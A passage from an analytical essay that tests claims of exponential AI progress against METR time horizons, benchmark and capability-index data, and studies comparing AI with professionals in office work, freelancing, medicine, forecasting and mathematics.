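The November result shows faster growth than either forecast from February. By 20 November a horizon of 12 hours would have grown to about 33 hours with a doubling time of 196 days, 55 hours with 131 days and 75 hours with the new figure of 110 days. However, the new tasks may account for some of the difference. The January revision had shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth without any new progress, a larger change than the drop from 131 days to 110. It is safer to conclude that growth had not slowed in the nine months after Amodei spoke.

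### Why no point on the scale is human level

METR builds its scale from tasks that people have completed, so no point on it automatically represents the human level in Amodei's third premise. If somebody fitted the same curve to people's attempts, people would have a finite horizon too. METR's professionals made 558 attempts at the machine-learning tasks and the software tasks longer than a minute, and 286 succeeded. A 50% success rate is therefore a stricter standard than it sounds, since skilled people succeeded only about half the time.

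The length of a task also depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues had contractors make some repairs to METR's own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The models performed about as well as the contractors' times predicted, and worse than the maintainers' times predicted. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. If the same ratio held for longer work, Opus 4.6's 12 hours would correspond to between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours of an experienced employee's work. Reaching 12 hours of that employee's work would take another 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, or 10 to 18 months at one doubling every 131 days.

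Programming is also only one kind of work. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. In some fields, the time people need for a task barely predicts whether AI will succeed at it. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own experiment with questions about videos, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same weak link across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A model can still improve in such a field, but its progress can't be measured well in hours.

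Even the software tasks are tidier than most real work. METR rated them on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the task is novel or the situation changes while someone works on it. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the average score was 3.2 out of 16 and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on the messier tasks of a given length but were improving on them as quickly as on the tidier ones. This suggests that progress is not confined to puzzles, but it does not settle the matter because the test included no tasks from the messier half of the scale. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the tasks AI handles in daily work at OpenAI and Google are far shorter than extensions of METR's trend line would suggest.

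METR accepts most of this. It gives three reasons why an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can automate every job: the contractors lacked context, the tasks came from a narrow range of fields, and the tasks were tidy. Kwa and colleagues instead base their argument on the growth rate. Even if the measured lengths were wrong by a factor of ten, they argue, the trend would still lead in under a decade to AI that can do a large share of software tasks lasting days or weeks. An error of that size would delay the trend by 3.3 doublings, which is 14 months if the horizon doubles every 131 days and 21 months if it doubles every 196. This argument holds if the error is constant, but not if AI improves more slowly on messy work than on tidy work, because the gap would then widen every year.

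### Half the time, or nearly always

An employer who needs dependable work will look at the 80% horizon, which is shorter than the 50% horizon. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* estimates that, at the original seven-month doubling time, AI should succeed four times out of five in about 14 months at tasks it can do half the time today. The two horizons had almost the same doubling time, so AI reaches a given task length later under the 80% standard, but the horizon grows at about the same rate.

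A model's time horizon shrinks as the required reliability rises. If the curve with β at 0.86 held up to 99% reliability, a model with a 12-hour horizon at 50% would have a horizon of only about three and a half minutes at 99%. Raising that to 12 hours would take 7.7 doublings, or 33 months at one doubling every 131 days. METR expects horizons at high reliability to follow a similar trend but does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring it would require many more tasks, nearly all of them very short, and a few faulty ones could spoil the result. Jonas Moss, in a critique that Nguyen and Fithian cite, argued that even the 80% figures are wrong by a factor of ten.

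Reliability matters less when a computer can check the answer and a failed attempt does little harm, because a company can run the model several times and keep the attempt that passes. Retrying helps less than the 50% figure suggests, though, because failures cluster on the same tasks. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if every attempt were independent, a model's repeated attempts at the same task would all have the same outcome in about 60% of cases, but the real share was 83%. Models mostly either can do a task or cannot, so a fifth attempt is unlikely to succeed after four failures.

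### How reliable the human times are

METR treats the length of each task as exactly known, although it is often based on a few people's times or a guess. METR used an expert's estimate for 29% of the 228 tasks because it had no valid timings. The share is much higher among the long tasks that determine the newest models' horizons. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 that take eight hours or more.

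METR's task lengths have known biases in both directions. Counting only successful attempts makes a task look shorter than it is, because the people who would have taken longest tend to give up or fail. But METR thinks its lengths are probably longer than an expert would need at work, because the expert would already know the project.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, measured how much these problems matter. Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals around the models' horizons by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts lengthened the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

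ErnestScribbler could not test for one possible bias in the doubling time. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, the recorded times for those tasks would be shorter than a typical professional would need. Correcting for this would lengthen those times and make recent growth look faster.

The software around a model also makes a small difference. When METR moved its tests to a different system, it ran five models on the same tasks in both the old system and the new one. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly lower in the new system, and o3's horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164, although that change could have been due to chance. All the new horizons stayed inside the old confidence intervals.

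### Whether a doubling always means the same thing

Nguyen and Fithian found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI. This mainly affects the estimates for models from around the time of GPT-4, whose horizons were between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest models, their method and METR's give nearly the same answer, so the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 does not depend on which method is right.

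The problem is more serious for forecasts. The longest task in METR's suite before the November update took people about 30 hours. About six of the 7.4 doublings between 12 hours and a working year lie beyond that point. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why longer tasks should keep getting harder at the same rate, and suggest that the relation between length and difficulty could become unusually steep or flat. If it became steep, models would be stuck at some task length for years, whereas if it became flat, a small improvement in ability would take them from tasks lasting weeks to tasks lasting years.

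Cotra gives a reason to expect a flat stretch. People can't usefully divide a one-hour job such as finding one bug, because each step depends on the last. A month-long project can be divided, and a project of several years nearly always should be. If long projects are mostly bundles of shorter ones, then agents that can reliably do 80 hours of work might be able to make progress on a project of any size, with some managing the others. She thinks this probably won't work completely, because people on a large project rely on a shared understanding that no list of tickets contains. Dividing six months of work clearly enough that nobody needs that understanding might take two months.

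On this view, the working year in the table above is a poor milestone, because few year-long projects are a single task in the way that an hour spent finding a bug is. Cotra's colleague Tom suggested measuring a project by the calendar time a large team would need. That would avoid counting easily divided labour as difficulty, but it would also reduce the measured length of the largest projects, so the same models would show slower growth.

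### What could make the line straight, and what could bend it

METR's method does not assume exponential growth because, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, it estimates the horizons without using release dates. They do not challenge the exponential trend. METR also fitted a straight line in hours and a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a definite date, to the data up to March 2025. The exponential fitted much better than either. METR rejected an S-curve because growth showed no sign of slowing and because early data cannot determine the ceiling, a weakness shared by the curve that Ge and colleagues fitted.

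A good fit still needs an explanation before anyone can trust it to continue. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) sets out a simple one from earlier theoretical work. Suppose that a task has n steps, that the model has a chance ε of getting each step wrong, and that one mistake ruins the whole task. The chance of success is (1 − ε)ⁿ, and the number of steps at which it falls to one half is about

n = 0.69/ε.

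A model that makes errors on 1% of steps can manage a task of 69 steps, and one that makes errors on 0.1% can manage 693. Error rates tend to fall as a power of compute, as the loss does in pre-training. If compute grows exponentially, the error rate shrinks by the same factor every year, and the length of task grows by that factor. A new model can therefore look only slightly more accurate than the last one and still complete tasks twice as long.

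The explanation implies that the 50% horizon should be 3.1 times the 80% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues measured a ratio of four to six. It leaves out differences in difficulty between real tasks of equal length, and models' ability to notice and repair their mistakes. That ability is one of the things that improved most. METR's researchers read samples of failed runs and found that a GPT-4 model had got stuck repeating an unsuccessful action in 12 of 31, while o1 had done so in only 2 of 32. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), a study of AI on a set of mathematical programming puzzles, compared METR's curve with one based on exponential decay and found that the two ranked models similarly and gave horizons of similar size. The study treats such horizons as summaries of one benchmark, not as fixed properties of the model.

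If compute does drive the trend, slower growth in compute will slow it. If training compute has grown fivefold a year and the time horizon 3.6-fold, the horizon grows as compute to the power of 0.8. Epoch AI expects compute to grow only 2.4-fold a year once training runs cannot get any longer. At that rate the horizon would double about once a year, instead of every six months or so. With methods also improving at their present rate, it would double about every nine months. Both doubling times are still within Amodei's range, but at one doubling a year, a time horizon of one working year would be more than seven years away from February 2026.

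### The case that the speed-up was a one-off

Progress on METR's tasks sped up in 2024, when OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model and companies began to spend heavily on reinforcement learning. If that spending caused the acceleration, the doubling time should return to about seven months once companies can no longer scale up reinforcement learning cheaply. Ord thought they had nearly reached that point by the time xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025.

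Reinforcement learning would especially help with METR's original tasks, because a computer can score all of them. Part of the acceleration may therefore reflect progress on this kind of task more than progress in AI as a whole.

Early evidence for an unusual jump was modest. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, wrote that there had been good arguments for expecting horizons of eight hours by then, as companies scaled up reinforcement learning. GPT-5, which had just come out, had a horizon of a little over two hours. ryan_greenblatt put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, against 185 in 2024 and 210 historically, and saw no very large jumps despite the great increase in reinforcement learning. Growth was somewhat faster than before, which is harder to distinguish from ordinary variation than a large jump would be.

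The November 2026 result counts against a quick return to the old rate. Sixteen months after Grok 4, the doubling time was about 3.6 months, not the old seven, so predictions of a slowdown in 2026 have so far been wrong. The one-off explanation could still be right. A recent slowdown would barely show in a line fitted to a longer period, and something else may have replaced reinforcement learning as the source of the faster growth. One candidate is AI's own contribution to research, which METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined.

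Even if the slowdown came next, it would delay the forecast less than the argument's supporters might expect. Suppose the horizon doubled every 3.6 months until the end of 2026 and every 196 days after that. It would be about 100 hours in January 2027 and reach a working month that summer, about two months later than without the slowdown. It would reach a working year in the spring of 2029 instead of the spring of 2028.

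## Benchmark scores and combined capability indices

METR's record starts in 2019 and consists mostly of software tasks. Ordinary benchmarks cover many more subjects, and some are older. Most report the percentage of tasks a model gets right, which is easy to understand but cannot keep growing exponentially because it stops at 100.

Amodei cited OSWorld to Patel as an example. It tests whether a model can do everyday jobs on a computer by reading the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. As he recalled, scores had risen from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in some fifteen months. Anthropic published similar figures of 14.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024 and 66.3% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. By Amodei's numbers, the score doubled about every seven months, but it cannot double again because the maximum is 100%.

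### The life of a benchmark

Nearly every model scores close to zero on a hard new benchmark, so the scores reveal little at first. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable. Once models can solve the easier problems, scores climb steeply, then level off near 100%, or lower if the test contains mistakes. The benchmark is then saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish a good model from a better one. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

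Most of the rise in scores on Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest group of problems, took less than a year. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5*, a page comparing that model with its rivals, gives scores of 2% to 20% for leading models from the autumn of 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, reports 98%, and the best score has since reached 100%. The writer Benjamin Todd put the best September result on FrontierMath more generally at 94%.

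Benchmarks from before the chatbot era followed a similar curve. In the ImageNet contest, which ran from 2010 to 2017, programs had five guesses at the category of each photograph. The winner's error rate fell from 28% in 2010 to 16% in 2012 and about 2% in 2017. The share of correct answers rose only from 72% to 98%, while the error rate halved about every two years. An error rate can shrink exponentially for much longer than a score can grow, though mistakes in the test eventually stop the decline.

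| Benchmark | Earlier best score | Later best score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, five guesses | 72% (2010) | 98% (2017) | 7 years |
| OSWorld, Anthropic models | 15% (October 2024) | 66% (November 2025) | 13 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 20% (October 2025) | 98% (September 2026) | 11 months |

The table cannot establish that progress is speeding up, although it seems to show this. Ho and colleagues warn that a rapid series of saturated benchmarks can mislead, because scores alone don't show how much harder one test is than the next. Test writers also target what current models cannot do, so there is always a new benchmark on which scores start low and can rise a lot.

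A high score does not always mean that a model has mastered the skill in the benchmark's name. Epoch AI (2025) found that OSWorld relied on simple tasks and that success often depended on interpreting ambiguous instructions. OpenAI now also reports results on a successor, OSWorld 2.0, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7%.

### Putting different tests on one scale

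Schools have a similar problem when they want to compare pupils who sat different exams. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, solves it by estimating the ability of each pupil and the difficulty of each question together. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this to AI models and whole benchmarks. The central formula is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

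where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

Suppose there are two tests, an old one and a new one, and that a is 0.1 for both. Model X took only the old test, model Z took only the new one, and model Y took both.

| Model | Old test | New test | Capability |
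|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | – | 100 |
| Y | 88% | 12% | 120 |
| Z | – | 50% | 140 |

If X's capability is 100, the old test's difficulty is also 100, because X scored 50% on it. Y scored 88% on the same test, which puts its capability 20 points higher, at 120. Y scored only 12% on the new test, so that test's difficulty is 20 points above Y's capability, at 140. Z scored 50% on the new test, so its capability is also 140. Z is therefore 40 points ahead of X, although they never took the same test. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the real index does this for 41 benchmarks at once, using a computer to find the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the scores.

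The value of *a* helps explain why some benchmarks saturate so fast. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and the puzzle test ARC-AGI have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4. But a model needs to gain about 35 points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and only 13 on ARC-AGI. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, that takes two and a half years on WeirdML and eleven months on ARC-AGI.

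The formula also shows that an old test can understate progress. Ho and colleagues, whose paper provides the method behind the ECI, use a larger unit and set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense test from 2019, to zero and its a to 1. On their scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, which gives expected WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. That ten-point difference corresponds to nearly two years of progress at the average rate in the paper.

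### What the index has recorded

Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The scale has no maximum. The table lists some of the models that had the highest score when they were released. Most of the scores come from Epoch AI's September 2026 data.

| Release | Model | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.5 |
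| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 166 |

Scores on the index have risen less smoothly than a fitted line suggests. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that GPT-4 held the top position for almost a year, a record. The model that replaced it scored only 0.3 points more. In February 2024, anyone judging by the index could reasonably have concluded that progress had stopped, but it sped up soon afterwards.

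Epoch AI fitted two joined straight lines to the highest scores between December 2021 and December 2025 and found a bend in April 2024. The index rose by about 8 points a year before the bend and by more than 15 after it. The 90% interval for the date of the bend runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and the later rate could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier one. Ho and colleagues' method for finding such changes wrongly detected acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none, so a bend in one index is weak evidence by itself.

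Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this more thoroughly by comparing how well eight shapes of curve predicted results that had not been used to fit them. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizons, an index built from mathematics tests and one built from WeirdML. On all but the WeirdML index, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for other models. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. Several curves that keep accelerating predicted the results nearly as well, so three years of data cannot show whether AI progress sped up once or is still speeding up.

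The updated figures are 6 points a year for models without reasoning and 14 for the leading reasoning models since September 2024. Epoch AI fitted the trend line for reasoning models to those released up to June 2026, and the line predicted a highest score of 165.6 in early September. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166. The highest score is now 173, about four months ahead of the trend line, which predicts 169 for early December with a 90% interval of 165 to 175. However, Epoch AI recalculates all scores as results come in, and Claude Opus 4.5, for example, has moved from 150 to 152.

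Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, and the same two models lead the ECI. Anthropic has adapted Epoch AI's code for an internal index built largely from its own tests. Scores on that index are not comparable with the public ones.

### What a straight line on the index means

The index's linear growth of 14 points a year does not contradict Amodei's claim, because the index has no natural zero and its percentage growth therefore depends on where the scale starts. The highest score has risen by 37% since GPT-4. If Epoch AI added 1,000 to every capability score and every difficulty score, the predicted test results would stay the same, but the rise would be about 4%.

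A different relabelling turns the straight line into an exponential. Define a new capability score that doubles with every five index points, A = 2^(C/5), and convert difficulty in the same way, B = 2^(D/5). The formula becomes

expected score = 1 / (1 + (B/A)^k),

with k equal to about 7.2 times a. It predicts exactly the same result as before for every model on every benchmark, so no benchmark score can show which version is right. On the new scale, however, capability grows sevenfold a year. This is also the form of METR's curve, with the length of a task in place of B and a model's time horizon in place of A.

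The straight line therefore does not settle whether growth has been exponential, but it does show that progress has been regular. Epoch AI's calculation uses no release dates or compute figures, so the method does not force the highest scores into a line. This regularity supports the looser reading of Amodei's claim, that AI has improved as steadily as computer chips did. The change in slope in 2024 is meaningful on either scale, as faster linear growth on one or a shorter doubling time on the other.

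### From index points to hours of work

Researchers have tried to give the index a more concrete meaning by converting it into METR's time horizons. Ho and colleagues fitted a line to about 60% of the models that METR had measured and checked it on the rest. Their formula is

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58),

and it accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizons. It gives GPT-4 just under 4 minutes, where METR had measured 5.4, and GPT-5 about 3 hours, where METR had measured 2 hours 17 minutes. Frontier models gained 0.55 of Ho and colleagues' units a year, which implies a doubling time of four to five months.

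Single benchmarks predict METR's results less well. In the same study, the doctoral-level science test GPQA Diamond accounted for 75% of the variation, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, predicted METR's results worse than guessing the average, though both measure programming.

Even the full index can be a poor guide to a particular model's time horizon. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 fits this pattern well, since it scored five points higher than Opus 4.5 and its time horizon was a little more than twice as long. But GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 had nearly the same score, and METR first measured their horizons at 137 and 289 minutes, a doubling apart.

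The conversion can also change when somebody adds data about a different model. In February 2026 one forecaster extended the index with newer tests to predict METR's results for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex. The first calculation put Opus far ahead, mainly because of its very high score on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2. Google then published many scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro, including another high one on ARC-AGI-2. Adding them made the test appear easier, and Codex came out slightly ahead of Opus. The forecaster had fitted the conversion to only eight models and had distrusted the first result, guessing 8.7 hours for Opus, whereas METR measured about 12.

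Growth rates vary less between benchmarks than levels do. Time horizons based on WeirdML doubled about every five months, close to METR's rate, but were almost four times as long as METR's. Errors in level still matter in long forecasts, because converting scores to time horizons magnifies them. An error of 0.3 in Ho and colleagues' units, about half a year of progress, multiplies or divides the horizon by three. They projected a horizon of 17 weeks for October 2028, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

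The same paper provides a test of Amodei's June claim that capability increases exponentially with computing power. Within three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each family trained with one recipe, capability rose in proportion to the logarithm of compute. Ten times the compute added about 0.39 units to the index, or eight months of progress at the frontier. This corresponds to a fourfold increase in task length, so task length grew as compute to the power of 0.6. The index shows the log-linear returns that Amodei described to Patel, and neither the index nor task length grew exponentially with compute.

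Ho and colleagues also estimate that better methods would add about 0.3 units a year (range 0.1 to 0.5) even if compute stayed constant, which is more than half of the total. If this is right, the index would keep rising at around half its recent speed after compute stopped growing.

### Teaching to the test

A model may do well on a benchmark because its training data contained the questions, a problem called contamination. Developers can also train specifically for the kind of task a popular benchmark uses, or publish only their best results. Any of these would raise scores without an equal gain in ability.

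Epoch AI accepts that optimising for benchmarks can inflate some models' scores, and says there is some evidence that developers of openly published models do this more. It runs many of the tests itself and uses independent leaderboards that publish every result, to guard against selective reporting. Test writers can keep their questions private, and they continue to produce harder tests. Memorising the answers to an old benchmark would not help a model on a new one, yet scores on new benchmarks have soon risen too.

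How a test is run can affect scores as much as contamination does. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the organisers' standard set-up and 99.9% with software adapted to OpenAI's system, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026). OpenAI's announcement gave the higher figure, which leaves almost no room for improvement on the test, although the model missed more than a third of the points in the standard set-up.

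These problems affect a trend less than they affect a single score. If developers had inflated results by the same amount every year, the slope would be unchanged. They matter more for the acceleration of 2024, when companies began using much more reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, the subjects that dominate the indices. METR's tasks have the same bias, so the two records are not independent evidence of an acceleration, even though both speed up at about the same time.

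Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, where a single straight line fitted the data best. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. This suggests that the speed-up may be confined to the kinds of work companies trained models for, but the WeirdML data include only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too little to rule out a change in pace.

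A single number also hides differences between skills. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on a mathematics version of the index and 164 on a software engineering version, on which Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. An index covers only the abilities that someone has managed to test. In July 2026 Epoch AI introduced a benchmark based on a complex board game, and the results suggested that AI struggles to learn from experience, the ability Patel thought was missing. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

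### Whether any series covers ten years

A series that tested Amodei's claim of ten years of exponential growth would have to start in 2016 and still be running.

| Series | Period covered | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet contest | 2010 to 2017 | Recognising objects in photographs |
| METR time horizon | 2019 to 2026 | Length of mostly software tasks |
| ECI, extended version | December 2021 to December 2025 | Combined benchmark scores |
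| ECI, standard version | 2023 to 2026 | Combined benchmark scores |
| Training compute | 2010 to 2026 | Resources used, not capability |

Only the compute record covers the whole decade. Epoch AI tried to extend its index to earlier years by accepting models with fewer test results. It found only two usable models from 2019 and 2020 and went back no further than December 2021.

More data would not fully solve the problem, because the leading systems of 2016 did different things. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go that year, could not read a question, and ImageNet's winners could only label pictures. In the invented example above, X and Z were comparable because Y had scores on both tests. No such system linked AlphaGo to the first language models. Researchers could give the old tests to today's general models, which can process images and play games, but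 the results would not show how AlphaGo compares with GPT-2 in general ability. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may score low on its index even if they excel in their own field. A general index for 2016 would probably show very little capability.

Amodei's "Big Blob of Compute" hypothesis connects the periods by giving the same explanation for improvements in game-playing systems and language models. If that is correct, it makes sense to treat progress in image recognition, games and language as one trend. But evidence for a common cause does not measure progress across these areas, and nobody has a capability score that doubled steadily from 2016 to 2026.

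The missing years affect the wording of the claim more than the forecast. Under Farmer and Lafond's formula for forecast errors, a three-year forecast based on seven years of data, the length of METR's record, has a typical error only about 5% larger than one based on ten years. With four years of data, as in the extended index, the error is 16% larger. If the change of pace in 2024 made earlier data irrelevant, a forecaster in February 2026 had only about two years of relevant data, and the error would be almost 40% larger.

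## Tests of AI against people

Benchmarks and time horizons track how fast AI is improving, but most of them don't show where human level is. Checking Amodei's third premise, that human level is only a few doublings away, requires comparing people and models directly. Researchers have done this in office work, freelance projects, medicine, forecasting and mathematics. The results range from a 2.5% success rate for the best AI to a proof that mathematicians had failed to find since 1859.

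### Office work

The broadest comparison is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. People in these occupations work mostly on a computer and together earn $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own jobs. Each task asks for a finished product, such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or an engineering design, and often includes reference files. An expert needs about seven hours on average to complete one.

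For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a professional's, both unlabeled. Each comparison took more than an hour. In the first results, from October 2025, the graders judged the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, to be as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. Two months later, OpenAI announced GPT-5.2 and reported that it scored 70.9%.

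Ties count in the model's favour, so a model exactly as good as the professionals would score above 50%. If a tenth of comparisons were ties, for example, it would score 55%. GPT-5.2's score still means that it beat the professionals more often than it lost, unless the graders called more than 40% of the comparisons ties. Two experts judging the same pair agreed only 71% of the time, so individual verdicts were fairly noisy.

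The models often lost through carelessness, which is easier to fix than a lack of knowledge. When experts preferred the human work, the most common reason was that the model had not fully followed the instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly on formatting. GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points when Patwardhan and colleagues told it to check its work thoroughly and to look at its documents as images before submitting them.

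However, GDPval leaves out much of what makes office work hard. The request contains all the necessary context, whereas an employee has to find out what the task is before doing it. The model answers once, with no conversation. The test also excludes tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge, private data, specialised company software or talking to other people. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave models less context, the models performed worse.

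### Complete freelance projects

In the same month, a test of whole projects gave a very different result. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on Upwork, in fields including animation, architecture, product design, video production and data analysis. The projects took people 28.9 hours on average (median 11.5) and cost $633 on average. Each AI agent received the original brief and files, and trained evaluators decided whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the freelancer's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or about six.

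The results differ from GDPval's partly because an average project is about four times as long as an average GDPval task. If a project consisted of four such tasks, each with a 47.6% chance of success, the agent would complete all four only about 5% of the time. The kind of work also matters, because many projects require video, sound or 3D models, while AI companies have concentrated on text and code.

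The 2.5% score also exaggerates how far AI is behind a typical freelancer. The standard for each project is work that a professional had already completed successfully, so people score 100% by definition. A second freelancer given the same brief would sometimes fail, as METR's professionals did in about half of their attempts at its longer tasks. The index also leaves out back-end programming, one of the strongest areas for AI, because evaluators could not easily judge it on their web platform. But it also excludes projects that require dealing with people, which might be harder for AI than anything in the test.

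A rough calculation converts the 2.5% success rate on 11.5-hour projects into a 50% time horizon of about 10 minutes, assuming success falls with length as it does on METR's software tasks. GPT-5's horizon on METR's own tasks was then over two hours. Getting from 10 minutes to 11.5 hours would take about six of Amodei's doublings. Starting from October 2025, AI would complete half of these projects by early 2028 at one doubling every 131 days, or by early 2029 at one every 196. Both dates fall within Amodei's "small number of years", but they assume that AI improves as quickly at freelance work as at software tasks. Mazeika and colleagues found steady improvement from model to model when evaluators compared AI agents with each other, but they did not measure a doubling time.

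### Medical diagnosis

In a study published in *Science*, Microsoft compared its AI system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians on a narrower skill, diagnosing simulated cases. Both had to work towards a diagnosis by asking questions and ordering tests, which is more realistic than choosing from a list of answers. The company described the study in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026).

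| Cases | AI correct | Physicians correct |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The physicians had reference materials for the hardest cases, so memory alone does not explain the AI's lead on them. But a generalist in a hospital would normally consult a specialist about such a case, and the study did not compare the AI with a team of specialists. The emergency cases are better evidence about ordinary medicine. The AI still led by 33 percentage points on those, compared with 47 on the hardest cases.

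A simulated case also removes some of the difficulty of seeing a patient. Real patients forget symptoms, describe them badly or hide them, and a doctor notices things that nobody thought to write down. Besides diagnosing patients, doctors have to examine them, treat them and persuade them to accept treatment. The study is strong evidence that AI has become better than the typical generalist at working out a diagnosis from information it can request, but it does not show that AI could replace that generalist.

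### Forecasting

Forecasting contests are unusually fair comparisons because nobody knows the answers when the contestants reply, so a model cannot have seen them in its training data. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, people and AI systems give probabilities for future events and earn points for accuracy once the outcomes are known.

In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. No AI had won it before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). A contest winner may be lucky, so a comparison between teams is more informative. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), Ben Wilson of Metaculus compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was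 similarly small in spring 2026, but about 20 points a year before that.

AI therefore caught up with professional forecasters between the spring of 2025 and the spring of 2026, around the time of Amodei's speech. The professionals are far better than the average person, so AI must have passed the median adult earlier. The contests don't test the ability to choose what to forecast. Metaculus supplies questions with a deadline and a precise rule for deciding the answer, whereas a company or government first has to work out which questions matter.

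### Mathematics

In mathematics, AI has gone from beating students to solving problems that no person had solved. The Decoder reported that at the 2025 final of the ICPC, the leading university programming contest, which requires much mathematical reasoning, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11. In July 2026, two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, according to AFP. NDTV reported that seven of the 666 human contestants, about 1%, also got perfect scores. The contestants are among the best school pupils in the world, so "most humans", however defined, would not do better than them on this kind of problem.

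The definition of powerful AI, the higher standard, includes proving unsolved theorems, so research is a better test of it than contest problems, which have known solutions and take a few hours at most. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it as correct the next day.

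The comparison group for this result is every mathematician who had tried the problem in 167 years. But Alpöge guided the approach, so the AI was not working alone. Alpöge told the writer Zvi Mowshowitz that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". A month earlier, OpenAI's models had also proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about waves.

In January 2026 Amodei had written only that models were starting to make progress on unsolved problems. Ten months later they were solving some of the most famous ones, so he was right that they had little further to go in mathematics. The proof does not resolve Hassabis's doubt about whether AI can come up with the question. Bernhard Riemann had posed this one, and a computer could check the answer.

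### Work that calls for judgment

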